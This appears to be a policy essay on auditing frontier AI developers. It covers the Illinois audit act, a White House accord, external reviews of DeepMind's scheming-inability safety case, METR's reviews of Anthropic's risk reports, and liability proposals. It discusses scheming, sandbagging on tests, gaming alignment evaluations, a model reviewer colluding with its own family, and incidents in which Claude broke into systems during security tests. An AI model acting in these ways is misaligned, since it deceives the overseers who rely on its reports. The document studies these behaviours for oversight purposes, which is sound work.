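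The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and nothing in the act stops it from replacing a strict one the following year.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. To protect its secrets, the developer may insist that the auditor work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor without notes could find it hard to defend an opinion in court three years later.

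The auditor's report must explain whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods and the kinds of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The officials therefore do not automatically see the redacted material, though the developer must keep the full version.

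This is an audit of compliance, so a developer can pass by writing a weak framework and following it. A different section of the act requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and the auditor has to examine incidents only as far as the first section and the developer's own framework cover them. A reader of such an audit might not learn whether OpenAI had lost control of its agents 27 times or 80.

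A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report and does not require auditors to be licensed or insured. It leaves other laws in place, so an injured person could still sue the auditor for fraud or negligence, but would have to prove a duty of care, as the women with PIP implants did.

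A clean audit could also help the developer in court. If the attorney general accused it of falsely claiming to follow its framework, the developer could argue that it reasonably relied on a competent auditor. This argument would not help if the developer were accused of breaking the framework, because good faith is no defence to that.

### What six companies promised the White House

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The accord had no deadlines. The White House published some in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

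| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check compliance |

A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31, since there is no date by which the auditor must finish. The government cannot fine a company for missing any of these deadlines, because the commitments are voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. For now, the law mainly applies to what companies say about their audits. A company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor could face a claim under the false-statement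 laws that California is using against OpenAI.

Anthropic began working with outside evaluators before the deadlines. In October it gave "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It is also working with Accenture and SecureBio. Its stated criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and it believes they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

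Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do this job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify some of METR's staff, and objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. Revocable access is the most serious of these problems because it can prevent a report altogether, whereas social ties may only make it milder. The Illinois act partly solves this from 2028, since a developer that dismissed its auditor would have to find another or risk a penalty.

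### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running, to cause such harm. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

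*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers assessed the safety case. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total across the group. They worked almost entirely from published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

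The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method of looking for any credible doubt that could change a safety case's conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone to avoid groupthink. They then worked together to determine how the model could cause harm, check the logic of each step, and weigh the evidence. They also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify using the model.

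They found the main claim unclear. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they chose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They could not tell whether the safety case covered the model alone or also the tools and memory attached to it. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

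Barrett and colleagues' most damaging objection was to the idea that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from this idea that an AI would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, but the CrowdStrike case is enough to refute a claim that such harm cannot happen. Managers might quickly catch anyone who did this on purpose, as DeepMind could reply, but only after the computers had crashed.

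The reviewers also found that DeepMind's tests provided "moderate confirmation" that the model could not reliably perform the stealth tasks DeepMind had designed, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked dangerous stealth in real use. They reached the same two conclusions about situational awareness. One reason for the gap is that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

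The review supports the opinion that DeepMind's published safety case did not justify its conclusion, but it does not establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it released the model or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. They also set out to show that the model was unsafe, which is a good way to counter a developer's optimism but may make a gap look more important than it is. DeepMind's internal files might have answered some of their questions.

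### How METR agreed with a report it found inadequate

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what the developer intended. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, though METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

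Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low in July 2026, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The two opinions are compatible because Anthropic did not base its conclusion on alignment alone. METR was persuaded mainly by the models' limited capabilities.

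Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is seriously misaligned and, if it is, a 0.5 per cent chance that it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe without getting caught. The overall risk is then 0.1 per cent. The auditor might call that low, even though a 20 per cent chance of misalignment is substantial. If the next model is more capable and the 0.5 per cent rises to 40 per cent, the overall risk rises to 8 per cent, even if the evidence about alignment is the same. An audit opinion that relies on a model being too weak to cause a catastrophe therefore needs replacing when a more capable model arrives.

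METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for showing auditors unredacted documents.

METR had split its opinion in this way before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. The claim relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

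An accountant who lacked evidence for a company's accounts would normally qualify the opinion or decline to give one. METR's practice is more useful to a regulator, who needs to know how worried to be as well as whether the paperwork is good enough. But the company may quote only the half that supports its own position.

### More access, less to publish

For two publications in November, METR saw much more, including a private version of the risk report and other internal data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

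| Review | What the reviewers saw | The developer's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind safety case, April 2026 | Published documents and one clarification | Comments on a draft |
| Anthropic, misalignment, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Veto and redaction, neither used |
| Anthropic, automated research, November 2026 | The private report and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information, used heavily |

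METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. A reader who knows that evidence is missing can discount the conclusion. The veto Anthropic held in October, which it did not use, was worse in one respect, because the public may never learn that a vetoed review existed.

METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Such a finding could have legal consequences in Illinois, where the act requires developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to comply with their frameworks. A developer whose models crossed a threshold would violate the act if it had not taken the steps it promised, even if the risk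 was low.

### Wording an auditor's opinion

After a review like METR's in October, an auditor could write something like this:

> We read the developer's internal risk report and did not test its models. We believe the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, mainly because they could not have caused one covertly. However, the report does not contain enough evidence to rule out that the models are misaligned, and our review might have missed it if they are. This opinion does not cover later models. The developer could have vetoed or redacted this opinion but did neither.

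The belief and the gap in the evidence are in the same sentence, so the developer cannot easily quote one without the other. Readers can tell from the date and the reason when the opinion will go out of date. An auditor who wrote "we certify that the models are safe" would be claiming knowledge that nobody has and would risk the kind of fraud claim that Cardozo allowed in *Ultramares*. "We found no evidence of misalignment" would be safer for the auditor, but because an auditor who never looked could truthfully write the same thing, it would be less useful to the reader.

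Auditors need to state compliance separately from their opinion of the framework itself. An Illinois auditor could truthfully certify that a developer had followed its framework and add that the framework's requirements were too weak. The act allows that second opinion but does not require it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for audits and worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests.

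This objection is powerful against opinions about the level of risk, and METR's own caveats support it, but it is much weaker against audits of facts. An auditor does not need a mature science of misalignment to check whether the company ran the tests it described, or whether the incident total in a report matches the log. Illinois's requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" makes sense for factual audits, but it will be hard to apply when judging the quality of a risk assessment.

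### When AI supplies the evidence about AI

Developers increasingly use AI to gather the evidence that an auditor sees. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts, and the company disclosed three incidents in July. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR's outside review, and they contained a fourth incident.

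Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, finding the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but a search that catches only 70 per cent of incidents would still catch all four about a quarter of the time.

A model that reviews transcripts from its own family may also share the flaws it is meant to catch. If Claude tends to see a certain kind of recklessness as normal, it may behave that way in a test and then fail to flag the behaviour as a reviewer. The August risk report has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model's criticism of such a report can be useful, because people can check whether it is right. Its approval is less useful, because a model with the same blind spot would approve in good faith and a scheming model would have a reason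 to approve.

A second model's approval may add little. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 claims from safety cases, 200 of them false. Model A approves all the true claims and 20 of the false ones. Model B is equally accurate, so it also approves 20 false claims. How much Model B's approval adds depends on whether these are the same 20 claims.

| Who approved the claims | Claims approved | False claims among them | Share false |
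|---|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 820 | 20 | 2.4% |
| A and B, if their errors are independent | 802 | 2 | 0.2% |
| A and B, if they share 16 of their 20 errors | 816 | 16 | 2.0% |

Model B catches nine-tenths of model A's mistakes if their errors are independent, but if the two models mostly miss the same errors, B's agreement is little evidence that A is right. The auditor can't distinguish these cases by accuracy scores, since B scores the same in both. The auditor could test for overlap by planting known false claims and comparing which ones each model misses. Using a model from another developer might reduce the overlap, but many models learn from similar text.

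A person could also check a sample of the claims that both models approved. For the last row of the table, checking 150 of the 816 claims would give about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. The person should use the original records, because a summary written by one of the models could contain the same mistake.

Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's stealth tests were less independent of each other than their number suggested, so passing all of them is weaker evidence than passing the same number of independent tests.

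### Who should be liable

The simplest proposal is to hold the signatory responsible for everything. Barrett and colleagues recommend that organisations take responsibility for their safety cases and act as the author, and Florida's highest court took a similar view of lawyers who sign AI-assisted briefs. The main objection is that a developer may be unable to detect a flaw in a supplier's tool or an auditor's work, and that suppliers and auditors have less reason to be careful if they never pay damages. But the developer can sue them under its contracts or hire better ones. An injured stranger can do neither and is better off with one obvious defendant. The proposal works less well if the damages exceed what the developer can pay.

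Another approach is to license auditors and make them carry insurance, which the EU already requires of most notified bodies. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposed that a government body license private organisations to certify frontier developers, and revoke the licences of careless ones. Cotra's doubts about the science apply here, since a licensing body might base its standards on tests that turn out to be easy to game. Insurance also has limits, as Anthropic has warned its investors. But licensing requirements could begin with less contentious matters, such as conflicts of interest and record-keeping, and the threat of losing a licence would give Illinois a sanction against auditors, which it now lacks.

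Ball would also give certified developers a safe harbour from tort liability when customers misused their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The objection is that developers would look for the most lenient certifier and victims would lose their claims. Ball answers that a lax certifier could lose its licence. That would help only if officials noticed the laxity in time, and they might not until somebody was hurt. The safe harbour would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve customer misuse.

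METR's reviews raise the practical problem of deciding which audit opinions should qualify a developer for a safe harbour. If the auditor thinks the risk is low but the evidence is inadequate, the developer should probably not get full protection. It would be fairer to let the developer use the audit as evidence of reasonable care, and let the other side point to the caveats.

Developers could also be required to disclose their use of AI and keep logs of it, like the provenance record in Moghaddam's design. Critics can fairly object that a general disclosure would be uninformative, because AI developers now use AI in almost every document. A narrower rule would avoid this problem by requiring the developer to name the model that produced or judged the evidence for each important claim, and to say whether that model belongs to the family under assessment. Auditors could then concentrate on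 claims checked only by models from that family.

### Anthropic's draft bill and its critics

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and would have let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

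Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised both the override and the high bar for blocking a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considered the draft stronger than a rival federal bill in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would displace so much state law. Anthropic conceded that the wording of the override was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied to Calvin that the company could have handled the matter better. He also defended its wider record, including its support for SB 53 when backing AI regulation was politically risky.

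There is a reasonable case for a single federal standard, since complying with several states' rules on the same subject adds little safety. Illinois already allows developers to follow a federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal law requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A federal law that met this condition would remove the duplication and keep the audits. If a federal law instead overrode the Illinois act without requiring audits, developers would be left with the voluntary promises they made to the White House.
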